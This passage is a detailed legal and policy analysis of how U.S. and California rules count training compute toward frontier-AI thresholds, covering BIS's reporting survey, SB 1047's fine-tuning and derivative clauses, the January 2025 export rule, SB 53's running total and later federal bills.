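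MIRI (2024), a research nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, proposed that a company that unexpectedly decided to exceed the threshold should tell BIS promptly, for example within a business week. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, asked BIS to say when an idea for a training run counts as a plan. Under the proposed wording, a start-up that had outlined a large run but had no money to carry it out couldn't be sure whether to report it.

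A threshold of 10²⁶ operations per run would miss most fine-tuning, which MIRI noted can make a model much better in a particular area without adding much compute. BIS could still have learned about some of it. Once a company had reported one large run, BIS was to ask about "any ongoing or planned activities" related to training these models, with no minimum size. MIRI wanted BIS to ask specifically about fine-tuning for coding, cybersecurity and biology. A company with neither a run above the threshold nor a large computing cluster to report would not have received the questions.

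### What commenters made of the definition

The most direct public comment on the definition came from CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies. It complained of a "lack of clarity" in the terms "training" and "training run" and asked BIS to list the kinds of activity companies would not have to report. It didn't say which reading it preferred. MIRI discussed the threshold as one for pretraining compute, although the definition explicitly mentions fine-tuning. This suggests that even specialists didn't agree on what BIS meant to count.

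CCIA and another industry group, SIIA (2024), wanted BIS to draw on the counting principles in the Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, which appeared in May 2024, after the first survey. The brief treats compute as a property of a model. For example, when a developer combines several separately trained models and trains the result further, all the computation counts toward the new model. If a developer makes many post-trained variants of one pretrained model and each exceeds the threshold, the Forum recommends that the developer report only the best of them in each six-month period.

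These principles appear to favor adding the stages together, so industry's preferred method would probably have put the model with stages of 7 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ over the threshold. In return, a company that released a new version every month would have had far fewer reports to write. That might have been a reasonable trade for a government that wanted to know what the strongest models could do. However, the developer would choose which variant was "best", and a variant that scored lower overall could still be the most dangerous in one field.

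The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained using "primarily" biological data, and BIS left these models to a separate survey. Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, criticized the word "primarily" in its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. It compared a model whose training data is 60% biological with one that has twice as much data, 40% of it biological. The second has learned from more biological data in total but might avoid the lower threshold. The word also makes it matter whether the rule applies to each training run or to the whole model. If a company fine-tunes a general language model on DNA sequences with 2 × 10²³ operations, the fine-tuning run uses primarily biological data and is over the threshold, but the model as a whole has learned mostly from ordinary text.

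Others objected to the rule more broadly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted annual instead of quarterly reports and thought the proposal too vague for companies to implement. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*, argued for triggers based on a model's performance, because a model that uses less compute can be more dangerous than one that uses more. Performance triggers would avoid the problem of defining a run but would give up most of the advance notice, because a model can't be tested until it exists.

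### The end of the survey, the rule and the order

Comments closed on 11 October 2024, and President Donald Trump revoked the order a little over three months later. BIS appears never to have issued a final rule. Companies had answered the January 2024 survey, but the quarterly updates BIS planned as a follow-up seem never to have begun. In May 2025, the Trump administration also announced that it would rescind a January 2025 export rule that had its own compute threshold, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

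The revocation removed the instruction to collect this information but left the legal power in place. BIS had also based its proposal on the Defense Production Act and on an older order that delegated the president's powers under the Act to the Commerce Department. The department could presumably survey AI developers again, and it would then have to decide what counts as a run.

For now, federal policy relies on voluntary access shortly before release. The June 2026 order encourages developers to let the government examine their most advanced models 30 days before public release, as Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports. An earlier outline had suggested 90 days. The order also expressly rules out requiring a license or advance approval.

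## A separate threshold for fine-tuning: California's SB 1047

A few weeks before BIS proposed its definition of a training run, the California legislature passed SB 1047, which set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. A company that fine-tuned an existing model would have counted only its own compute toward that threshold. If it stayed below the threshold, the original developer would generally have remained responsible for the modified model.

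### Two routes to a "covered model"

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), imposed safety duties on the developers of "covered models". Until 2027, a model could become covered in two ways:

- A developer trains it with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million.
- A developer makes it by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million.

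The bill required developers to calculate the cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training or fine-tuning started. A company that owned its chips would therefore have used the rental price instead of its own costs, and a fall in prices partway through would not have changed the calculation. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a covered model's parameters "by exposing it to additional data". This definition is broad enough to cover most post-training, probably including reinforcement learning, where the additional data are the model's own rollouts.

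From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have set both operation counts and revised them every year. It could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

A company that crossed either threshold became a "developer". Before it started training, it needed cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

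A company that fine-tuned a covered model without reaching the fine-tuning threshold had none of these duties. The bill called most such models "covered model derivatives", a term that also included unmodified copies of the original and copies combined with other software. The original developer had to take reasonable care that derivatives didn't cause or materially enable a critical harm. Some of its duties, such as shutdown and incident reporting, applied only to derivatives it controlled, but the general duty of care also applied to those it didn't control.

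When fine-tuning exceeded the threshold, the fine-tuner took on the developer's duties. The original developer's safety protocol still had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to create another covered model in a dangerous way.

### From a percentage to a fixed number

AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) dates the first version of the bill to 7 February 2024. When the bill reached the Assembly's privacy committee in June, it counted a fine-tuned model as a derivative unless the fine-tuning took more than 25% of the compute used to train the original model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's hearing analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), reproduces that wording alongside the committee's changes.

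To apply a percentage threshold, a fine-tuner has to know how much compute the original model took to train. The draft therefore required developers that let others fine-tune their models to give those fine-tuners enough information to tell whether they had exceeded the threshold.

The bill was less clear about models fine-tuned with more than 25% of the base model's training compute. Such a model was no longer a derivative, but it was covered only if it met the main test of 10²⁶ operations and $100 million. Suppose one company trains a base model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and another fine-tunes it with 6 × 10²⁵, or 30% as much. If the main test counted only the second company's compute, the new model would have fallen below 10²⁶ operations and nobody would have been responsible for it.

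The committee replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations and made any model fine-tuned with at least that much compute a covered model in its own right. For a base model of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, the old and new rules gave the same threshold. For a base model of 10²⁷, the old threshold would have been 2.5 × 10²⁶ while the new one stayed at 3 × 10²⁵, so responsibility would have passed to the fine-tuner after much less fine-tuning.

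The committee also closed a loophole. The earlier text exempted derivatives from most requirements without specifying that another company had to own them, so a developer could have copied its own model onto different hardware and claimed the exemption for the copy.

The committee's staff doubted the new number in the same document that introduced it. For the smallest covered models, 3 × 10²⁵ is nearly a third of the original compute, and the original developer would have to vouch for everything that anyone did within that range. "It is not clear that this is possible," the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote. It noted that leaked specifications suggested OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI told customers that a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about one part in 65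 million. A change in behavior is usually harmless, so the comparison doesn't show where the threshold should be, but it does suggest that fine-tuning below 3 × 10²⁵ can change a model a lot. The committee responded by letting regulators adjust the number from 2027.

In June the bill's fine-tuning provision still had no dollar threshold. The $10 million condition had been added by the time the legislature passed the bill at the end of August, probably to reassure small companies that build on open models. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which is favorable to the bill, says that anyone who fine-tunes a model with less than $10 million of compute "is not a developer and has no obligations under the bill".

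At plausible prices, a company spending less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have been far below 3 × 10²⁵ operations anyway. But the dollar test would have kept it exempt even if the agency had lowered the fine-tuning threshold, for example to 10²⁴ operations in 2027.

### Which test decides

Suppose a developer rents H100 chips at $2 an hour and runs them at 40% of their peak speed, which is 989 trillion operations per second per chip.

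Operations per chip-hour: 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.42 × 10¹⁸

Fine-tuning: 3 × 10²⁵ ÷ 1.42 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 21 million chip-hours, or $42 million

Training: 10²⁶ ÷ 1.42 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million

Both amounts are above the dollar minimums, so coverage depends on the operation counts. A model trained with just over 10²⁶ operations is covered, and so is a fine-tune of it that uses 3 × 10²⁵.

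The two dollar tests have very different margins, though. The $100 million test begins to matter once the rental price drops below about $1.42 an hour, and the $10 million test only below about 47 cents. Faster chips have the same effect as cheaper ones if they rent for the same price:

| Assumptions | Cost of 10²⁶ operations | Cost of 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Operations needed to pass both training tests | Operations needed to pass both fine-tuning tests |
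|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 an hour, 40% utilisation | $140 million | $42 million | 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| $1 an hour | $70 million | $21 million | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| $2 an hour, chip five times as fast | $28 million | $8.4 million | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| $2 an hour, 10% utilisation | $562 million | $169 million | 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁵ |

As compute gets cheaper, the $100 million test raises the amount of training compute needed for a model to be covered. It also affects fine-tuning, because the second route requires a covered base model. At $1 an hour, a base model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations costs $84 million and isn't covered. Another company could then spend $35 million fine-tuning it with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds both fine-tuning thresholds, and the resulting model still wouldn't be covered.

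This can happen even if prices don't fall. The bill did not distinguish between number formats, so a developer that switched to the H100's faster 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation would pay about $70 million for 10²⁶ operations.

Reinforcement learning has the opposite effect, because its utilisation is lower. At the 10% utilisation in the last row of the table, $10 million buys only 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, so a fine-tune that reached 3 × 10²⁵ would cost many times the $10 million threshold.

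Whether a model near the $100 million threshold crossed it could depend on how the developer calculated the "average market price" of compute. The bill didn't specify which chips to include or whether to use discounted long-contract rates. On H100s at 40% utilisation, 10²⁶ operations cost $98 million at $1.40 per GPU-hour and $105 million at $1.50.

### Base models below the line and repeated fine-tuning

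Only a fine-tune of a covered model could qualify by the second route, so a company could do any amount of further training on a smaller base model without triggering it. Cursor's Composer 2.5 is close to a real example. By the earlier rough estimate, Cursor added about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than the fine-tuning threshold, and spent about $46 million on them under the assumptions above. But its base model took well under 10²⁶ operations to train, so the fine-tuning threshold would not have applied. The combined total of about 4 × 10²⁵ is also too low for the first route.

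The bill is less clear when the combined total does exceed 10²⁶, as in the earlier example of a model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations of pretraining and 5 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning. The first route applied to a model "trained using" more than 10²⁶ operations, which suggests adding the two. The bill's definition of fine-tuning supports this, since it covered only further training of covered models and their derivatives. Further training of a smaller model would simply be training. But the bill elsewhere called 10²⁶ the "initial compute threshold" and defined a developer as whoever "performs the initial training". It never defined initial training, so a developer could have argued that this meant pretraining alone.

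Adding the compute from both stages seems the better reading if one company had done both. If two companies had split the work, the model might have been covered without having a developer, because neither company had used enough compute on its own.

The same problem arises when several companies fine-tune a covered model in turn. Suppose company A fine-tunes one with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and company B then fine-tunes the result with another 2 × 10²⁵. No clause stated whether to add the two. The derivative clause applied to a copy "that has been fine-tuned" with up to 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and a natural reading is that B's copy has been fine-tuned with 4 × 10²⁵. It would then no longer be a derivative, and the original developer would no longer be responsible for it. But B could argue that it isn't a developer either, because it used only 2 × 10²⁵ itself.

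A single company could also have benefited from the gap. Six rounds of reinforcement learning, each using 5 × 10²⁴ operations and costing $7 million, would total 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $42 million. Together they would meet both fine-tuning tests, but each round counted separately would meet neither. The bill had no rule for deciding whether to count such rounds separately or together.

### The derivative clause, read literally

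The clause on derivatives had a more basic flaw. In June it took in every copy of a covered model fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10²⁵ operations, whatever the cost. The enrolled bill, the version that went to the governor, added that the fine-tuning must cost more than $10 million. This gives the following result for a fine-tune of a covered model:

| | Fine-tuning costs $10 million or less | Fine-tuning costs more than $10 million |
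|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Neither a derivative nor a new covered model | Derivative: the original developer is responsible |
| More than 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Neither a derivative nor a new covered model | New covered model: the fine-tuner is responsible |

The left-hand column almost certainly reflects a drafting mistake. In the definition of a covered model, the dollar condition exempts small fine-tuners. The drafters seem to have copied it into the definition of a derivative, where it exempts the original developer instead. For the two definitions to fit together, the derivative clause should have applied to fine-tuning that used less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations *or* cost no more than $10 million.

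At $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, $10 million buys about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. Read literally, the clause therefore covered fine-tunes between 7 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵ operations. It excluded smaller ones, which make up nearly all fine-tuning, including the cheap fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards.

Supporters evidently didn't intend this, since the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative as any copy or modified version of a covered model. A court might have accepted that reading, because the bill required courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes. The court could also have relied on the separate clause on copies combined with other software, because people nearly always run a fine-tuned model as part of a larger program.

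Even on the literal reading, the original developer would have kept some responsibility. The bill required the developer's safety protocol to explain how it tested for the risks of "post-training modifications", which included removing safeguards and fine-tuning, regardless of how much the fine-tuning cost. The bill also barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of materially enabling a critical harm, and a model that becomes dangerous after a few thousand dollars of fine-tuning might well pose that risk.

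### Who should answer for a modified model

The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, objected that developers could be liable for downstream uses "over which they have no control". It thought this would discourage companies from releasing open models, and that liability should rest with the user who intends the harm. These comments, quoted in the committee's analysis, predate the June amendments but also apply to the final text. A company that has published a model's parameters can't recall them or watch what others do with them. It also couldn't have passed the liability on to its users, because the bill voided contract terms that required people to take on liability in exchange for access to a developer's products.

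Supporters replied that the bill asked only for reasonable care, which ordinary negligence law already requires. The June version had asked for "reasonable assurance", which sounds more demanding. According to the section-by-section summary, judges would often have asked whether the harm would have happened without the developer's actions, and a developer would not have had to shut down copies of an open model on other people's computers.

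Each side is right about a different kind of fine-tuning. If someone removes an open model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars, the original developer could have foreseen it and tried the same thing before release. A company that spends $30 million on reinforcement learning may teach the model skills that the original developer could not have predicted, and it can afford its own safety tests. It would make sense to hold the original developer responsible in the first case and the fine-tuner in the second. The threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations was too high to divide responsibility this way, because a $30 million fine-tune falls below it on the assumptions used here. Read literally, the derivative clause was wrong in both cases, because it made the original developer responsible for the $30 million fine-tune and left out the cheap one.

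### The January 2025 export rule

A few months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, federal officials went back to defining a threshold as a percentage. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required companies to get a license before exporting the parameters of a closed model (one whose developer hasn't published its parameters) trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. It exempted exports to recipients headquartered in the US or 18 partner countries if the recipients met security conditions.

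This rule was much clearer than SB 1047 about what to count. It defined "operations" as those used for pretraining "and any subsequent training, such as fine-tuning". The definition left out collecting and curating training data, and its worked example followed the 6 × P × D formula.

It also covered data generated by other models. If more than 10% of a model's training operations involved unpublished data from a single other model, the company had to add the operations used to generate the data. If the generating model was closed, the company had to add that model's training compute too. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of them on unpublished text from a closed model whose training took 1.5 × 10²⁶. Its total would be at least 2.3 × 10²⁶. The rule would have closed the distillation loophole that Casper and colleagues worried about.

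These words may also apply to reinforcement learning, because the rule treated different checkpoints of a model as a single data-generating model. If so, the 10% test creates a sharp jump in the compute that counts. For example, a model might use 9 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and then learn from one in ten of its rollouts, so that generation takes about 3.3 times as much compute as learning. If learning takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, it is about 9% of the training operations, so generation doesn't count and the total is 9.9 × 10²⁵. If learning takes 1.1 × 10²⁵, it is about 11%, so generation counts and the total rises to about 1.4 × 10²⁶. A regulator could have avoided the jump by always counting generation as part of training, since the definition also called for counting "all steps" of training.

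The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule added together the compute from all training stages, so it didn't need a fine-tuning threshold to cover further training of a controlled closed model. Any such training produced another controlled model. The rule's separate test for added training kept some models out of the controls. The Bureau recognized that people might need to fine-tune open models for beneficial uses, and didn't want a small amount of extra training to subject the result to export controls.

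A closed model built on an open one was exempt unless the added training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the total training operations, whichever was higher. For example, if a company adds 2 × 10²⁵ operations to an open model trained with 9 × 10²⁵, the total passes 10²⁶, but the model is exempt because the addition is too small. If the company adds 4 × 10²⁵ instead, the addition is 31% of the 1.3 × 10²⁶ total, so the company needs a license to export the parameters.

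The rule was ambiguous about what the 25% was a percentage of. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, treats the 25% as a share of the total, including the added training. This fits the rule's reference to "operations", a term that covered every stage. Added training that makes up 25% of the total equals a third of the open model's compute, the proportion the European Commission later chose for modified models. But this reading makes the fixed number pointless, because the rule applied only to models with at least 10²⁶ operations in total, and 25% of such a total is at least 2.5 × 10²⁵.

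The other possibility is 25% of the original model's compute. The same rule used that measure for approved data-center operators. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), these operators couldn't train a controlled model in most countries, but they could fine-tune one with up to 25% of the training operations of "the original AI model". For an open base model of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the exemption would end at 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations of added training on this reading and at 10²⁶ on Perkins Coie's. Perkins Coie's reading fits the text slightly better, although the pointless fixed number suggests that the drafters may have meant the original model's compute.

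On either reading, a developer could have published a model partway through its training and then continued training it privately up to the limit. Sharing the published version with rivals would have been a serious drawback, but a large round of reinforcement learning could have put the private version well ahead. The exemption had no waiting period like the six months that Casper and colleagues suggest for a developer's own open releases.

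The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the exemptions made the control on model parameters largely symbolic. The control had little to apply to in January 2025. Perkins Coie put the threshold at roughly double the training compute of the most advanced models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security knew of no open model above it. The control would have mattered more as closed models passed 10²⁶, unless an open model had caught up with them.

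The rule didn't last long enough for that. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, and the Trump administration announced that month that it would rescind the rule. AGORA now lists the rule as defunct.

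## A running total: California's SB 53

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 53 uses a single compute total for each model, which rises as the developer trains the model further. It has no separate threshold for fine-tuning, no test of what the compute cost, and no rules on derivative models.

### How a released model becomes a frontier model

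A foundation model is a general-purpose model that learns from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The law, as AGORA reproduces it, defines a frontier model as a foundation model that "was trained using" more than 10²⁶ operations. The total starts with the compute used in the model's first training run. It also takes in the compute for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" when a developer builds on an earlier model.

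SB 53 explicitly counts compute cumulatively. Under the 2023 order, a developer could have argued that "trained" meant pretraining alone. SB 53 rules out that reading by naming fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It also refers to a "preceding foundation model", so a new version's total includes the compute counted for the model it came from.

In the example at the start, a developer stops pretraining at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, releases the model, and then runs four rounds of reinforcement learning of 5 × 10²⁴ each. Under SB 53, the model becomes a frontier model in the third round:

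| Release | Running total | Result under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9 × 10²⁵ | Below the threshold |
| After round 1 | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | Below the threshold |
| After round 2 | 10²⁶ | Not yet a frontier model, because the total must exceed 10²⁶ |
| After round 3 | 1.05 × 10²⁶ | Frontier model; the developer must publish a transparency report |
| After round 4 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Frontier model; a new report if the version is "substantially modified" |

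From round 3 on, the developer must also report any critical safety incident involving the model to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These duties don't cover earlier versions, so if an incident involves the round 2 version, which some customers may still use, the law only encourages a report.

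A model's total includes the compute spent on it and on the models it was built from, but not the compute spent on other models built from the same original. Suppose the developer makes two products from the original model, one for programming and one for medicine, and spends 8 × 10²⁴ operations on each. The developer has used 1.06 × 10²⁶ operations altogether, but each product's total is 9.8 × 10²⁵, so neither is a frontier model.

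Many current models may be able to cross the threshold this way, since Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ operations.

### What goes into the total

It isn't clear which modifications the word "material" limits. It may limit only the unnamed "other" modifications, in which case all fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count, however small. Or "other material modifications" may imply that the named methods are examples of material modifications, in which case trivial fine-tuning doesn't count. The first reading fits the word "any" better, but the second has some support from a federal bill that borrowed the sentence and changed "material modifications" to "substantial modification". The sponsors' summary, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), shortens the list to the original run "and any subsequent substantial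 modification", as if fine-tuning were one kind of substantial modification.

The choice hardly matters for a single small job, which adds almost nothing to the total. It could matter for a company like Cursor, which releases improved versions of its model several times a day, because updates that might be immaterial individually could add up to a material amount over a year.

The "other" modifications presumably include midtraining and further pretraining on new text. Changes that involve no training, such as giving a model new tools or having it generate longer reasoning, shouldn't add to the total even when they make the model much more capable.

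The compute used to generate rollouts probably counts. The law refers to computing "for" reinforcement learning, which is broader than the operations that adjust the parameters, and a model can't learn by reinforcement without first generating attempts. The same argument covers a grader model that scores them. Counting rollouts can put a model over the 10²⁶ threshold. Suppose a model uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations in pretraining and then learns from one rollout in ten, in the proportions used earlier. If learning takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, generation takes about 3 × 10²⁵. The total is 8.9 × 10²⁵ without generation and about 1.2 × 10²⁶ with it.

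When the rollouts are a product's ordinary answers to customers, the same computing serves two purposes. SB 53 has no rule for dividing it.

The case for counting synthetic data is weaker. A developer that uses one model to write training text for another hasn't yet trained or modified the second model. One could argue that this compute is "for" the training run that uses the text, but SB 53 doesn't mention data generation, unlike the January 2025 export rule, which had a detailed test for it. The more natural reading is that this compute doesn't count. A developer could then train a large model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and use 3 × 10²⁵ to train a smaller one from scratch on its outputs. The developer would still have duties for the large model, but it could sell the small one without a transparency report, even if the small one were nearly as capable.

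Discarded runs seem to fall outside the total as well. If a developer abandons a run and starts again from random parameters, nothing from the failed run remains in the finished model, and it would be odd to say the model "was trained using" that compute. If the developer instead rewinds a run by a week after a fault, the compute from the lost week is harder to classify. Casper and colleagues would count the compute in both cases, since the developer may have learned from the failure, but their principle concerns the compute used to develop a system, while SB 53 concerns the training of a model.

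The compute total has no start or end date, and releasing a new version does not reset it. Pretraining from 2024 counts toward the total of a version released today, and "any subsequent" training counts whether it happens a month or five years after release.

Developers can answer most of these questions for themselves, at least for now. SB 53 doesn't require them to publish a model's training compute or report it to the state, so a company that leaves rollouts out of its compute count doesn't have to disclose that. A dispute would probably surface only if the Attorney General, the only official who can sue for penalties, investigated why a company hadn't published a report.

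### Who is a frontier developer

SB 53 puts its duties on "frontier developers", but a company can train a frontier model without qualifying as a frontier developer. To qualify, the company must have "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", and must have used, or intend to use, enough computing power in training that model to meet the specifications in the model definition.

The reference to intention avoids the 2023 order's problem with the past tense. If the developer in the example planned all four rounds of reinforcement learning from the start, it became a frontier developer on the first day of pretraining. If it decided on each round as it went, it became one when it started the third. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these happened.

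The law is harder to apply when a company builds on another firm's model. Suppose company A publishes the parameters of a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and company B fine-tunes it with 10²⁴ more and sells the result. B's version is a frontier model because its total includes "the original training run", no matter who ran it. Whether B is a frontier developer depends on whether the second test counts A's compute or only B's.

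If it counts only B's own compute, B is far below the threshold and has no duties. This is the more natural reading, since the law refers to the computing power "the person" has used. If any amount of training were enough, the rest of the definition after "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" would have no purpose. Other parts of the law support this reading. The legislature's findings mention "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and the yearly review is meant to reserve the term for developers "who are themselves at the frontier".

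The argument for covering B is that the developer test refers to the specifications for a frontier model, which include the compute of the original run. B's model took 2.01 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and B has in a sense used all of them by starting from A's parameters. The counting sentence also refers to a developer that modifies "a preceding foundation model" without requiring the developer to have made that model. A court would have to interpret the law liberally to serve its purposes, which include tracking the most advanced systems.

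The results differ in two of these three cases:

| What the second company does | Model's total | Only its own compute counts | The base model's compute counts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 10²⁴ to a base of 2 × 10²⁶ | 2.01 × 10²⁶ | Not a frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| Adds 4 × 10²⁵ to a base of 7 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Not a frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| Adds 1.2 × 10²⁶ to a base of 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.26 × 10²⁶ | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |

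Each reading gives poor results in some cases. If only a company's own compute counts, the model in the second row is a frontier model without a frontier developer, so nobody has to publish a report or disclose an incident. SB 1047 had a similar gap. In the first row, company A has duties for the model it released but probably none for B's version. SB 1047 would often have made A responsible for B's version too.

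The broader reading closes these gaps but covers far too many companies, almost certainly more than the legislature intended. A start-up that spent a few hundred dollars fine-tuning an open frontier model would have to publish a transparency report when it released the result. That would be a small burden, but a bank with $1 billion in revenue that did the same fine-tuning would become a *large* frontier developer and have to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, even if it only used the model internally.

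Legislative staff described the test in yet another way. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes a frontier developer as someone who trains or plans to train a frontier model and "has access to the level of compute required". Because this test depends on access to compute rather than use of it, a cloud company that did a little fine-tuning would meet it by owning enough chips to train a frontier model, while the start-up would not. The final text doesn't mention access, so the description probably matters little, though it does tie the compute to the company rather than to the model.

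Some of the loose wording may be due to haste. The committee attributes the two tiers of developer to recent amendments, the last of which came on 5 September 2025. The committee considered the bill on 11 September, and the Assembly passed it the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

The definition also treats corporate groups inconsistently. The law counts affiliates' revenue when deciding whether a frontier developer is "large", but the compute test refers only to the person that did the training. If one subsidiary pretrains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations and a sister company adds 5 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning, neither has used 10²⁶ operations on its own. A court might disregard an arrangement made only to avoid the law, but the text doesn't expressly require it to.

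### When a modified version needs a new report

Once a model is over the threshold, when the developer must report depends on deployment rather than the model's compute total. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", and the phrase is separate from the counting rule's "material modifications", whose compute is added to the model's total.

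In the report, every frontier developer must give the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions on use, along with a website and a way to contact the company. A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card, which many companies already publish with a new model, can serve as the report.

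Under SB 53, each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it determines that a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The law sets no minimum standard for this, so developers help decide when they must make disclosures. A company could base its test on added compute, capability test results, the time since the last report, or its own judgement.

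Suppose the developer in the example chooses a 10% increase in training compute as its test. After the report on round 3, each further round adds about 5%. If the framework measures the increase from the last version the developer reported on, the developer must report again after three more rounds. If it measures from the version just before, the developer could run twenty more rounds and nearly double the total without publishing a second report.

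A compute test could also miss large changes in capability, such as the jump from GPT-4o to o1. Testing capabilities directly would catch such a change, but the company would have to run the tests on every version and decide how much improvement is substantial.

A large developer can be fined for not following its own framework. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so they have only the ordinary meaning of "substantially modified" to go by.

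A developer owes a transparency report when it deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to others. A company that trains a model past the threshold and keeps it for its own researchers therefore doesn't owe one. A large frontier developer must still send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

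### The yearly review

The California Department of Technology's yearly review, first due by 1 January 2027, covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature must vote on any revision. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covers, but the Assembly committee lists the removal of that power among the changes made to address opposition.

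Of the department's criteria, simplicity is the one a running total meets best, since there is one threshold and no prices to look up. It does worse at letting a company know before training whether the law will apply. A developer that starts a pretraining run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations may not know whether it will later use another 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, since that may depend on how well the model sells.

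Verifying a running total from outside the company is even harder. An outsider would have to connect several years of computing records to a particular model, possibly across different cloud providers, and separate the rollouts from the answers sold to users. Requiring developers to record each model's total and report it to the state would help, but that would create a new reporting duty, not just a new definition.

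The law firm Orrick and the Assembly committee disagree about whether the threshold will become too low or too high. Orrick's guide, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), notes that more models could cross the threshold as computing improves and investment continues, and presents the review as a way to stop the law from gradually covering more developers than intended. The running total adds to this growth, because models can cross without a new pretraining run. The committee worried that developers may need less compute over time to make a model capable of catastrophic harm. Raising the threshold would address Orrick's concern but worsen the problem the committee raised. The committee's analysis notes that the department may recommend criteria based on capabilities instead, which could address both, though companies would then find it harder to know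 before training whether the law applies.

The California Department of Technology must also consider thresholds in international standards and align its recommendations with any federal definition consistent with SB 53's purposes. It invited comments on all three definitions through an online form that was open until the end of May 2026. As of August 2026, the state's list of required reports, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing.

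### New York and the federal bills

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has the same basic threshold as SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares both state laws with a federal draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, and finds that all three define frontier models as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Only the federal draft sets a minimum revenue for every frontier developer. In California and New York, a company with little revenue can be a frontier developer if it uses enough compute. A revenue minimum would exempt the start-up that fine-tunes an open model, however a court read the developer test, but it would not exempt the bank.

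The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, copied California's counting rule almost word for word. Under the July text, the total includes the original run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification" of a preceding model. But the bill defines "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a frontier model is *deployed*, such as releasing its parameters or adding a feature, that makes a new risk assessment necessary. This definition doesn't fit the counting rule, because releasing parameters takes no training compute. The definition also applies only to models that are already frontier models, although the counting rule needs it for models still below the threshold.

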